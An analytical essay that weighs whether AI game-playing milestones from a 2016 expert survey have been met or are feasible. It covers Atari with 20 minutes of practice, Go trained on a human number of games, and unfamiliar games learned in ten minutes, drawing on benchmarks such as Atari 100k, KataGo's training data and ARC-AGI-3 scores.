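But the survey form gives an example of how to count. Its "hundreds of hours" for the deep Q-network include only hours of the actual game, although the network studied each moment about eight times. The question about Go similarly counts the games AlphaGo played against itself but not the many continuations it considered before each move.

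A judge should also leave out imagined play on principle, because a limit on play limits how much an agent can find out about the game. A model that the agent built from 20 minutes of play contains only what those 20 minutes revealed. If the agent has never seen what happens when it touches a ghost, it can't learn that by practising in the model. It could discover new things in a perfect copy of the game, so a judge should count every minute of practice there as real play. A model supplied by someone else would raise a separate problem, because game-specific knowledge is banned.

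Imagined play is therefore better classed as thinking than as playing, and a literal judge should not count it. A judge who did count it would reach nearly the same verdict, because some of the strongest agents don't use it. BBF predicts its own summaries of coming screens but never practises on them, and it wins 12 games on Atari 100k. Chen and colleagues' agent learns only from real frames and wins 14, as many as EfficientZero.

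Having less real play could favor either approach. Imagined practice would be more valuable because real practice is scarce, but a model built from 20 minutes of play would make more mistakes.

### Computing between frames

Agents also take time to learn, and the game is paused while they do. BBF needs about ten hours on half of an A100 for its 1.85 hours of play. Schwarzer and colleagues report that EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours with four graphics processors and 512 processor cores, and that IRIS takes a week on half of an A100.

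The clause limits play time and doesn't mention computing, so on the literal reading these hours don't count toward the limit. Similarly, if a novice plays for ten minutes, thinks about the game over lunch and plays for ten more, most people would call that 20 minutes of play. The question's writers could have limited the machine's total training time, but they wrote "play time".

The case for limiting computing time is stronger on the intended reading. A person who learns a game in 20 minutes does the learning during those minutes, and some respondents may have imagined a machine doing the same. But such a limit wouldn't weaken the machines' results very much. The weakened BBF needs an hour of computing for 40,000 decisions, which are 44 minutes of play, so a whole A100 could probably keep up with the game. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that BBF won nine games with this setting, while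 Schwarzer and colleagues found that it won 12 with the full one.

Keeping up on average isn't quite the same as playing live, though. In the standard tests, the game pauses after every fourth frame until the agent has chosen its next action, however long that takes. A game on a real console would keep running while the agent decided.

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, tested an agent under those conditions. Their team at Keen Technologies, a company founded by the game programmer John Carmack, built a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera films the game on a small screen. The games run on an emulator that doesn't pause for the agent. About 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, pass between something appearing on the screen and the joystick responding, not counting the time the agent needs to choose an action, so the agent always acts on a slightly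 old picture. Javed and colleagues compare this delay with human reaction times.

The agent learned while it played, updating after it sent each action and before it looked at the screen again. It improved at all six games the team tried: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. But it had five and a half hours on each, more than 16 times the milestone's limit, and in Pong it still lost more points than it won over the whole session. In the standard tests, BBF beats the human baseline in Pong after 1.85 hours. The two agents use different learning methods, so the delay probably explains only part of the gap.

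Small physical differences between robots mattered too. When the team moved a trained agent to a second robot of the same design, the agent did worse at every game. In Pong, it moved the paddle the right way but kept just missing the ball.

Javed and colleagues measured reward per time step and didn't compare their agent with people, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it would beat a novice. Nobody appears to have tested an agent on a live console with a 20-minute limit. The survey question requires only a higher score than novices after a certain amount of play, so insisting on a live test would add a condition, just as a speed limit would add one to the StarCraft question.

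## Atari in twenty minutes: novices, half the games and outside knowledge

The 20-minute milestone compares the agent with "human novices", so an agent that loses to the professional tester could still meet it. The tester had about two hours of practice on each game. Researchers have measured how well beginners play in only a few Atari games, so for most games it is not known how much easier a novice is to beat.

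### How good is a beginner?

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each of them one game they had never played. The team told players only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. Everyone had to play for at least 15 minutes and earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 that depended on their scores. Frostbite had 71 players, Amidar and Stargunner 19 each, and Venture 18.

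The players did better than random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes they passed the scores that a successor to the deep Q-network had reached after 115 hours. By the end of the 15 minutes they had reached the tester's level in every game except Amidar. But the chart shows each player's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average over about 20 games. One lucky game could put a player level with the tester on the chart, so typical play after 15 minutes was probably weaker than the chart suggests.

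The survey form has a footnote to another study of beginners, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). The paper reports that two of its authors tried Frostbite after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both beat the tester's average after at most 15 to 20 minutes of practice. The 20 minutes in the survey question may well come from this passage. The experiment was informal, though, and the two players knew more about the game than most novices would because they were writing a paper about it.

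These studies give exact scores for only one Atari game, Frostbite, so the table compares beginners and agents on that game. The last column is the human-normalised score, where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%.

| Player | Practice | Frostbite score | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 1.85 hours | 140 | 2% |
| SimPLe | 1.9 hours | 237 | 4% |
| Beginners, first game | None | 356 | 7% |
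| Beginners | About 5 minutes | About 1,000 | 22% |
| Beginners, first game after a video | 86 seconds of watching | 1,144 | 25% |
| Rainbow | 9 hours | 1,386 | 31% |
| Beginners, first game after reading the manual | None | 1,848 | 42% |
| The tester | About 2 hours | 4,335 | 100% |
| One of the two researchers | At most 20 minutes | 6,710 | 156% |
| The other researcher | 15 minutes | 7,810 | 181% |

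*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) reports the scores for Rainbow and SimPLe. After nearly two hours of play, both agents were still worse than people playing for the first time.

The milestone doesn't specify whether the novice also gets 20 minutes. By the straight-line estimate used earlier, an agent has 18% of its final Atari 100k score after 20 minutes. BBF's final median is 92% of the way from random play to the tester's score, so its median after 20 minutes would be about 17%. If novices scored below 17% in every game, BBF would beat them in half of the 26 games. In Frostbite, people start at 7% and reach about 22% after five minutes. So BBF might beat novices in half the games if the novices had never played them, but probably not if they had practiced for five minutes.

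This calculation is rough, and Frostbite is unusual because it is easy for people and hard for agents. In a fast shooting game, beginners may score close to random play for longer. The assumption about agents may also be too favorable. Kaiser and colleagues trained SimPLe with 20,000 decisions, or 22 minutes of play, and called the results poor, although 50,000 decisions were almost as good as 100,000. Some agents may do most of their learning just after the milestone's time limit.

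Someone who has played a game for 20 minutes is still a novice by ordinary standards. The milestone tests how quickly a machine learns, so it makes sense to give the person the same amount of practice. A judge who compares the machine only with people in their first two minutes of play is choosing the weakest novices.

Nobody seems to have published beginners' scores for the whole test set. Researchers who dislike the tester's scores have mostly asked for a harder standard. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), for example, provides human world records for all 57 games. Paying 20 beginners to play each game would cost at most $4,560 at the rates Tsividis and colleagues paid.

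### Half of which games?

The 26 games of Atari 100k are not a fair sample of Atari games. Kaiser and colleagues chose games that existing programs could learn. For the final list, they kept those on which either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play after 100,000 decisions. Their results tables cover 36 games, and the ten they left out include Asteroids and Ice Hockey. In Asteroids, SimPLe scored 794 and Rainbow 912, against 649 for random play and 47,389 for the human. In Ice Hockey, SimPLe did slightly worse than random play.

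This was a sensible way to build a benchmark, because a game that no agent can learn in the time allowed doesn't help to rank agents. But an agent that beats people in half of the 26 games has done so on a list that already excludes many games it would probably have done badly at.

Suppose an agent beats novices in 14 of the 26 games. The table shows how this result counts with different sets of games, depending on how the agent does on the other games in each set. The largest set is the list of 381 Atari 2600 games that Bellemare and colleagues used to create the standard test set.

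| Games counted | Wins needed for half | If it wins none of the other games | If it wins a quarter of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 13 | 14 (54%) | 14 (54%) |
| 57 | 29 | 14 (25%) | 22 (38%) |
| 381 | 191 | 14 (4%) | 103 (27%) |

The same agent meets the milestone when judged on 26 games and fails it when judged on 57 or 381. To win half of the 57, it would have to win 15 of the 31 games outside the benchmark, nearly the same rate as on the 26 that Kaiser and colleagues selected.

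The survey form probably refers to the standard test set. Its figure for the deep Q-network is based on the 49 games on which Mnih and colleagues tested it, and a system would need to win 25 of those. The 57 games researchers use now include nearly all of the 49 and are the natural modern equivalent.

The 57 games are also good evidence about the larger catalogue, since most of them came from a random draw. A random sample can show roughly what share of games an agent beats, though it can't easily show that the agent beats every game, which was the difficulty with the all-Atari milestone. An agent that won 40 of the 57 would very probably win more than half of the 123 games from which Bellemare and colleagues drew. A judge therefore needs to test more than the 26 games, but not hundreds.

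### What people know before they start

The machine is not allowed to use "game specific knowledge". People bring a lot of knowledge to a new game, though most of it isn't about that game. They expect keys to open doors, ladders to lead upwards and fire to be dangerous.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They wrote a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They made versions that looked different but had the same layout, rules and shortest route. For each version, they asked 120 new players to finish as quickly as they could, without telling them the goal.

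| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of keys, enemies and other objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins that kill | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
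| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

Players were slowest when they couldn't tell which things on the screen were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what a key or a spike is for mattered less. With every cue hidden, the game took about 11 times as long, and so many people gave up that the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Some who finished said they could do it only by memorising the game.

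The team also tested a learning agent on a simpler game. It needed about 4 million actions whether or not the pictures made sense, while people needed about 3,000 when they did and 6,500 when they didn't. In further tests, the agent got worse only when similar things stopped looking alike. So prior knowledge of what things look like explains part of the human advantage, but even without it people needed hundreds of times fewer actions than the agent.

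Tsividis and colleagues got a different result when they blurred the birds, fish and other creatures in Frostbite. Beginners who played the blurred version averaged 417 points in their first game, compared with 356 for the normal version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Differences between the experiments help reconcile the two findings. A key in Dubey's game works as players would expect, but a bird in Frostbite pushes the player around, which players wouldn't guess from real birds. The blurring also left the creatures visible as separate objects, and the ice and the igloo unchanged.

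None of this knowledge is specific to one game, so the clause doesn't forbid a machine from having it. A judge who required the machine to start with no knowledge of the world would be adding a condition, and the contest would be strange, since the novice has had decades of practice with objects.

Some researchers have built this kind of general knowledge into an agent. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, compared their agent, EMPA, with 300 people on 90 simple games in the style of Atari. EMPA starts with the idea that a game consists of types of objects that may push, destroy or pick up one another, and that some events win or lose the game. It then works as follows:

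1. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what has happened so far.
2. It deliberately brings together objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, to find out what happens.
3. It uses the rules it has worked out to plan a way to win.

People usually learned these games within a few minutes. EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90 games, and it learned more efficiently than people on about two thirds of them. An agent related to the deep Q-network was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

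These numbers make EMPA look like stronger evidence about the milestone than it is. The program receives a list of the objects on the screen, so it doesn't have to find them in a picture. It also searches for rules in the same language that the researchers used to write the games, so the correct rules are always among the possibilities it considers. Atari's programmers didn't use that language. *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a commentary on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that EMPA has too much built in and that none of this would be feasible for Atari games. The objection seems right about EMPA as it stands, but the experiment still shows how much an agent can gain from general knowledge.

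### Models that may have read the guide

The clause is much harder to apply to a model trained on text and video from the internet. Such a model has learned about keys and ladders, which is fine, but its training data probably also included manuals and walkthroughs for these games. Lake and colleagues point out that videos of expert Frostbite play are easy to find on YouTube.

Knowledge like this helps a lot. The beginners who read Frostbite's original manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game, about five times the score of those who hadn't. Reading the manual helped more than five minutes of play did.

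Read literally, the clause excludes a model that has learned the contents of a game's manual, because that is game-specific knowledge. A defender of such models could reply that in 2016 the phrase described how researchers set up programs like the deep Q-network, with one program, the same settings for every game and no hand-written rules for any of them. A general model fits that description, because nobody adapted it to Frostbite.

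That reply works better for the all-Atari milestone, which has no practice limit. There, the clause mainly stops engineers from writing a special program for each game. In the 20-minute question, the clause also protects the limit on practice. A model that has studied a guide has learned from many hours of somebody else's play, and the limit means little if those hours don't count. A judge should therefore reject a model that knows the guides, however they read the phrase, unless a lab can show that the knowledge makes no difference.

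A lab could test this by altering the games' pictures, as Dubey and colleagues did, or by changing rules and names so that the guides no longer applied. If the model still beat novices after 20 minutes, its success wouldn't depend on what it had read. The lab could also remove material about Atari from the training data, though it would be hard to be sure none remained.

So far, general models play Atari too badly for the question to matter much. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 games. Each run lasted 30 seconds of game time, and the game paused while the model chose its next one to ten moves. The prompt included the game's rules and advice on how to play, which would break the milestone's clause on outside knowledge even if the model had never read a manual. For 16 of the games, the team also had an agent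 trained on that game alone, and these agents came first in 14.

The models were mostly good at recognising what was on the screen and much worse at identifying how it moved. When asked which way something was moving, they were right 47% to 74% of the time. In one game of Breakout, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then sent the paddle the wrong way.

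The experiment didn't include a human comparison, so it doesn't show whether these models would beat a novice. The models also didn't get 20 minutes to learn. Keeping the full record of a 30-second run took more than 100,000 tokens, the units in which a model reads text and images. At that rate, 20 minutes would take over four million. The full record usually didn't help, and some models did nothing for long stretches when given it. A lab would need another way for a model to learn from practice, such as updating its weights or having it keep notes.

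Newer models may do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team used to classify the other models' mistakes, answered 93% of the motion questions correctly. The trend since 2025 also suggests rapid change. In Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues' *VideoGameBench* (2025), the best models at the time completed only 0.48% of a set of ten 1990s games, which are longer and more complicated than Atari games.

A more promising use of a language model is to have it help a conventional agent. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) describes a system that reads an Atari game's official manual and summarises the important information. When the system detects an event in the game, such as hitting an enemy, it uses the summary to decide whether to give the agent an extra reward. The agent learns faster because it gets feedback before it has scored many points. But official manuals are game-specific knowledge, so the system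 can't meet the milestone in this form.

The model could also write a program that plays the game, as GPT-6.1 Sol did for a space shooter. For Atari, it could spend the 20 minutes learning how things move and then write a controller with perfect timing. If it worked out the rules from the screen, the controller would contain only what it learned in those 20 minutes. The judge would still have to ask how much the model already knew about the game.

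### Practice on other games

A lab could avoid the problem of guides by training an agent only on other games. The survey's question about an unfamiliar computer game explicitly allows this, but the 20-minute question doesn't mention it.

One could fairly argue that the Atari question rules out outside training by not mentioning it, because AI Impacts explicitly allowed similar training in other questions on the same form. A system that has to recognise a new object from one picture "may train on labeled images of other objects", and one that has to translate a new language may have data from other languages. A strict judge could add that hours spent on other Atari games are also "training play time", and so count towards the 20 minutes.

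The best reading of the question is that an agent may train on other games as long as it hasn't seen the one it is about to play. The question excludes only knowledge that is specific to the game, and the word "specific" would be pointless if all earlier experience were banned. What an agent learns from Pong is not specific to Frostbite. The novices have usually played other games too, and that wouldn't disqualify them.

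In 2016 this permission was of little use. Lake and colleagues describe early attempts to transfer what a network had learned from some Atari games to new ones, which brought only modest benefits. Today a lab could have coding agents write thousands of Atari-like games, train a single network on them to learn new games quickly, and keep the real Atari games for the test. EMPA's results suggest that experience with how such games generally work could help a lot, though nobody seems to have shown this for Atari with around 20 minutes of practice.

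### Verdicts

Levermore marked the milestone as false in February 2023 because no public result had met it. The median respondent had given it a 50% chance within five years, so, as with StarCraft, his verdict did not affect the experts' Brier score.

It was also one of the four neglected tasks, along with Angry Birds. He guessed that labs would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of the four if they had tried. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, each would have had a chance of a little over one in three, so his "false" didn't mean "impossible within a year".

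The strongest argument that the milestone was feasible by then is that it requires little. An agent can ignore half of the games, including all those that need long plans, and focus on those where fast reactions win. Its opponents are beginners, whose average first game of Frostbite scored only 7% of the way to the tester's score. BBF and EfficientZero could probably have beaten people in their first few minutes of play in about half of the 26 games, and a lab that designed an agent for 20 minutes of practice would have done better.

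The best case against the milestone having been met is that beginners improve faster than agents do. If the novices also get 20 minutes of practice, some of them will play as well as the tester. A good agent with the same practice would beat the tester in about four of the 26 games. The other 31 games of the standard set include many on which the early agents learned nothing in nearly two hours. None of the later agents compared earlier has improved on EfficientZero's 14 wins, so the extra progress would have had to come from a new idea.

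The case against the milestone having been met by 2023 is stronger than the case for it. Counting it as met requires choosing both the weakest novices and the most favourable games, and still relying on an estimate of scores that nobody measured. If the novices get 20 minutes and the test covers all 57 games, it probably wasn't feasible by then. The answer for late 2026 depends mainly on whether the agent may train on other games. If it may, a lab using today's coding agents to write those games would have a better than even chance of succeeding within a year. An agent that had to learn each game from scratch would probably still fail.

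## Go from a human number of games, and an unfamiliar game in ten minutes

The Go question limits practice to as many games as the best players have played. AI Impacts gave a figure of about 50,000 for Lee Sedol, or five games a day for 28 years, which is generous and must include many quick games. The unfamiliar-game question allows training on other games, but less than ten minutes of practice on the new one.

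### How many games Go programs have needed

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. It was given the rules but no expert data, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). DeepMind reported two training runs in *Nature*, one of three days and one of 40. KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. Its main run lasted 19 days, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019).

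| Program | Games against itself | Multiple of 50,000 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | About 100 million (the survey form's estimate) | 2,000 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 98 | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 580 | Beat a stronger AlphaGo 89–11 |
| KataGo, 19 days | 4.2 million | 84 | Beat ELF OpenGo in 239 of 400 games |
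| KataGo, about 2 days | At least 440,000 (estimate) | 9 or more | Similar to a human professional |

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's method, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo therefore ended its full run well above human level, though the best players might do better against a program if they could study it first. The paper mainly describes an opponent that beat KataGo after researchers trained it to exploit KataGo's blind spots.

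The last row is an estimate. Wu tested his methods in training runs of about two days and wrote that the runs reached roughly professional strength. At a steady rate, the main run would have produced 440,000 games in two days. KataGo used small, fast networks at first, so the real number was probably higher.

None of the well-known Go programs has reached top-professional strength within 50,000 games. With the methods of 2019, a program that stopped training at that point would probably have been a good amateur. Wu mentions that several people had trained programs to strong amateur level in a few days on a single graphics processor. At the main run's average of about 8,000 games a day per processor, that is tens of thousands of games, or perhaps a few hundred thousand with small networks.

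### What made KataGo learn faster

KataGo's network looks at a position and estimates two things: how good each possible move is, as a probability, and who will win. Before moving, the program explores continuations one at a time. Each exploration, or playout, starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 · P · √(all playouts from this position) ÷ (1 + playouts of this move)

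where V is the average result that the search has found for the move so far and P is the network's probability for it. The search therefore tries the network's favourite moves early, and the bonus for each one shrinks as the search returns to it. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards the share of playouts that each move received, and its forecast of the winner towards the actual result.

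A game of Go lasts about 230 moves and ends in a single win or loss, which gives the network little information about which move was the mistake. KataGo therefore also predicts who will own each of the 361 points on the board at the end. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, the prediction errors show up in that corner. Fifty thousand games would provide 50,000 results but 18 million facts about ownership, though these overlap because neighbouring points usually share an owner.

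Wu removed each technique in turn and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and the final score | 1.65 times as long |
| Letting the network take in the whole board at once | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs, such as which stones the opponent can trap | 1.55 |
| Searching deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest | 1.37 |
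| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Trying unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the lesson | 1.25 |

Multiplied together, these factors make training about nine times faster. But the savings are in computation, and the milestone limits the number of games. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, yet it played almost as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in three days. One technique deliberately increased the number of games by searching with only 100 to 200 playouts on three quarters of the moves, which gave KataGo more results to learn from.

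Later search methods save computation too. A search with only a few playouts mostly repeats the network's first guess, so the network learns little from it. DeepMind's Gumbel AlphaZero (2022) picks a handful of candidate moves, divides the playouts evenly among them and drops the weaker half after each round. The network can then improve even with only a few playouts.

A lab aiming for the milestone would want a very long search on every move and many updates from every game. Wu's closest experiment is not encouraging. He gave one run 600 playouts on every move, so it played fewer games for the same computation, and he suspected that its network overfitted those few games early on. Atari agents that replay their experience hundreds of times have the same problem, and some of their remedies, such as partly resetting the network, might carry over to Go.

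### Which games to count

In the later part of its run, KataGo averaged about 400 playouts a move, or more than 90,000 a game. A judge who follows the form shouldn't count these playouts as games, just as they shouldn't count imagined play in Atari. Lee's 50,000 games likewise don't include the sequences he read in his head.

Counting a Go program's games is complicated because the program knows the rules exactly, so its search runs on a perfect copy of the game. A lab could play thousands of lines of play to the end during one search, train on the outcomes and report a single game, even though this is effectively self-play. A workable rule is to count every game that the program plays to the end and learns from, and to ignore lines that stop partway.

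Games that a system studies should count, since the question is about "training only on" a certain number of games. The original AlphaGo started by imitating about 160,000 games between strong players on an online server, which is about three times the limit. In *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021), networks learned from the last million games that KataGo had played. If a lab used only 50,000 of those to stay within the limit, a judge should still add the millions of games that KataGo needed to play well enough to be worth learning from. Otherwise a lab could copy KataGo's finished network and claim that it had trained on no games.

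One objection is that Lee also learned from other players. He studied the games of past masters, and the 50,000 counts only games he played himself. Allowing a program as many human game records as a professional studies in a career would be fair, but the question doesn't state this allowance.

The Go question, unlike the two about Atari, doesn't ban game-specific knowledge, so a language model could learn from Go books. But a model trained on the internet has probably also seen many game records, which a lab would have to filter out. Books would probably help most at the start, when a program like KataGo is still learning by trial and error to protect its stones. They are unlikely to teach the quick, accurate judgement of positions that a search needs. Wu's hand-written Go inputs, a rough guide to the value of explicit knowledge, saved about a third of the training time, far too little to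 close a ninefold gap.

A language model might contribute more as a programmer. Coding agents could try thousands of training methods on small boards, or write exact solvers for local fights, though a strict judge would count the games from those trials. If search doesn't count toward the limit and written knowledge is allowed, a top lab might have an even chance of beating the best players within the limit after a year's work. If a judge also counts lines that the search plays to the end and the games of any teacher, the lab would probably fail.

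### What the unfamiliar-game question requires

The lab can't write a special program for a game picked at random. But the question doesn't specify which collection the game is picked from. A random pick from the online store Steam could be a shooter, a farming simulator or an interactive novel, while picks from a collection of phone games would mostly be simpler. The question also doesn't specify how many random picks the system must handle, though the natural reading is that it must succeed on most of them.

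The phrase "including difficult ones" mainly stops a lab from restricting the draw to simple games. It raises the standard less than it seems to, because the system only has to match a beginner, and beginners achieve very little in the first ten minutes of a difficult game. Someone new to StarCraft II, for example, would probably lose to its easier built-in opponents.

The limit applies to "game time", so a slow model can take any amount of time to think while the game is paused. Pausing is possible in most single-player games but not in online matches. The question also doesn't exclude knowledge of the chosen game, so read literally, it allows a model that has read a complete walkthrough but hasn't played for more than ten minutes. A better test of learning would use games that nobody has written about.

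### New games with first-time human players

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, is such a test. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its designers tried to make every game unlike existing ones, and used no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out even the goal. The games are turn-based, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

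Ten members of the public tried each game once. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, so these players are a good match for the survey's novice. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it. It scores each level by comparing the number of actions:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%.

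This test is harder than the survey's milestone. The baseline for each level is the upper median of the people who finished it, which leaves out anyone who got stuck. The score also counts every action from the start, while the milestone allows some practice before the test. A system could therefore score well below 100% and still match a typical novice.

Scores have risen very fast. The table combines results from the foundation's launch paper, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the list of results on ARC Prize's website, and the figures Faisal (2026) reported in December in *ARC Prize 2026*.

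| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. For the higher Astra and Gemini scores, an adapter carried the model's reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled after OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material when it grew too long.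 Sol now finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard set-up to keep comparisons fair. That makes sense for ranking models, but the higher scores are more relevant to the survey question, because a human novice remembers what they were thinking a minute ago and the adapter contains no information about the games. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On new puzzle games of this kind, the best models now play better than the survey's novice.

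A judge shouldn't accept supporting software that suits only some games, because the milestone requires a system that can handle whichever game comes up. A team at Duke University built such software for ARC-AGI-3, working from three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another, so the people who wrote the software had evidently done part of the work.

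Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. In June it was leading with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). The survey question allows training on other games, so it permits a system designed for one family of games, but that system's score shows little about how well it would play Steam games.

That caution may apply to the general models too. The foundation believes AI companies' models have in effect trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. It cites as evidence that Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code correctly although the prompt did not explain it. If the same has happened with ARC-AGI-3, the latest scores partly measure practice on similar games. The survey's terms allow that practice, but few games in a random draw would resemble the ones practised.

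### Reading the screen, remembering and learning

The models of March 2026 could have failed because they couldn't work out the rules or couldn't read the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the foundation's private games, cleared every level of all five. The copies were inexact because some of the puzzles are spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, the result suggests that the model could discover unknown rules and had more trouble reading the grid.

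The foundation disagrees, arguing that perception can't have been the obstacle because Opus 4.6 solved some games from the same grids once it had the Duke software. But that software let the model analyse its past screens with code, which may also have helped it read them. OpenAI's result shows that lost memory explains another large part of the failure. The later scores show that models can now overcome all these problems when the picture stands still between moves.

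### Games that people play for fun

Most computer games have moving pictures, and the published results for these games are older and much worse. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, come closest to testing a random sample of games. They started from 7,500 games on Apple's App Store and Steam, and kept 100 that were popular, highly rated and possible to play within a few minutes. A language model rebuilt each one as a simple browser game, and people tested and corrected the copies. The filter removed most of the difficult games that the survey question includes.

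The team paid 106 people to play ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models had the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model chose its next moves. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score.

That figure is a geometric mean, so low scores pull it down a lot. The models scored almost nothing on 30–40% of the games, and the team counted any score below 1% as 1%. A model that scored 1% on 35 games and 25% on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of about 8%. So the models were typically well behind people on most games and close to zero on the rest. They did worst on games that require memory, planning and working out how things behave. Pausing had removed most of the need for speed, so slowness can't be the main explanation.

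GPT-5.2 was among the strongest models in that experiment. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose a lot between March and September 2026, so a new run would probably produce much higher scores, though it is hard to guess how much higher.

*VideoGameBench* is a weaker test of this milestone than it looks. It measures how much of a long 1990s game a model completes, and a person who had played for ten minutes wouldn't complete much either. The best score in 2025 was 0.48%, which came from reaching the first checkpoint of one game, Kirby's Dream Land, and nothing in the other nine, three of which are secret. Pausing the game for the model may not have helped at all. The best score rose to 1.6%, but the paused version has only three of the ten test games, and the same checkpoint averaged over three games gives exactly 1.6%.

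Better results on long games have often come with more help. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in 2025 with hints about the game and custom tools for finding paths.

General game-playing agents respond faster than chatbots. DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, builds on Gemini and follows instructions in three-dimensional games, including some it hasn't trained on. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. But DeepMind tested it on tasks that people set, which is easier than working out what to do in a new game and playing it as well as a beginner.

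Speed remains a problem when a game can't pause. GPT-6 Astra, which was almost perfect on ARC-AGI-3, did badly in Yu's real-time League of Legends test. This suggests that its weakness there is more in speed and control than in learning rules.

### Which milestone is nearer

The unfamiliar-game milestone is closer. General models already beat first-time players at one kind of new game. They still lack some skills, such as following moving pictures and controlling a mouse precisely, but AI companies also need these skills for agents that operate ordinary computers. Because the milestone limits game time and a lab may pause the game, one of the best-resourced labs could probably reach novice level on most randomly chosen games within a year. If the system had to play without pauses, the lab's chances would be below 50%.

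Far fewer people have a reason to work on the Go milestone, because anyone who wants a stronger Go program can easily have it play more games against itself. The survey's merged forecasts from 2016 put the two milestones in the same order.
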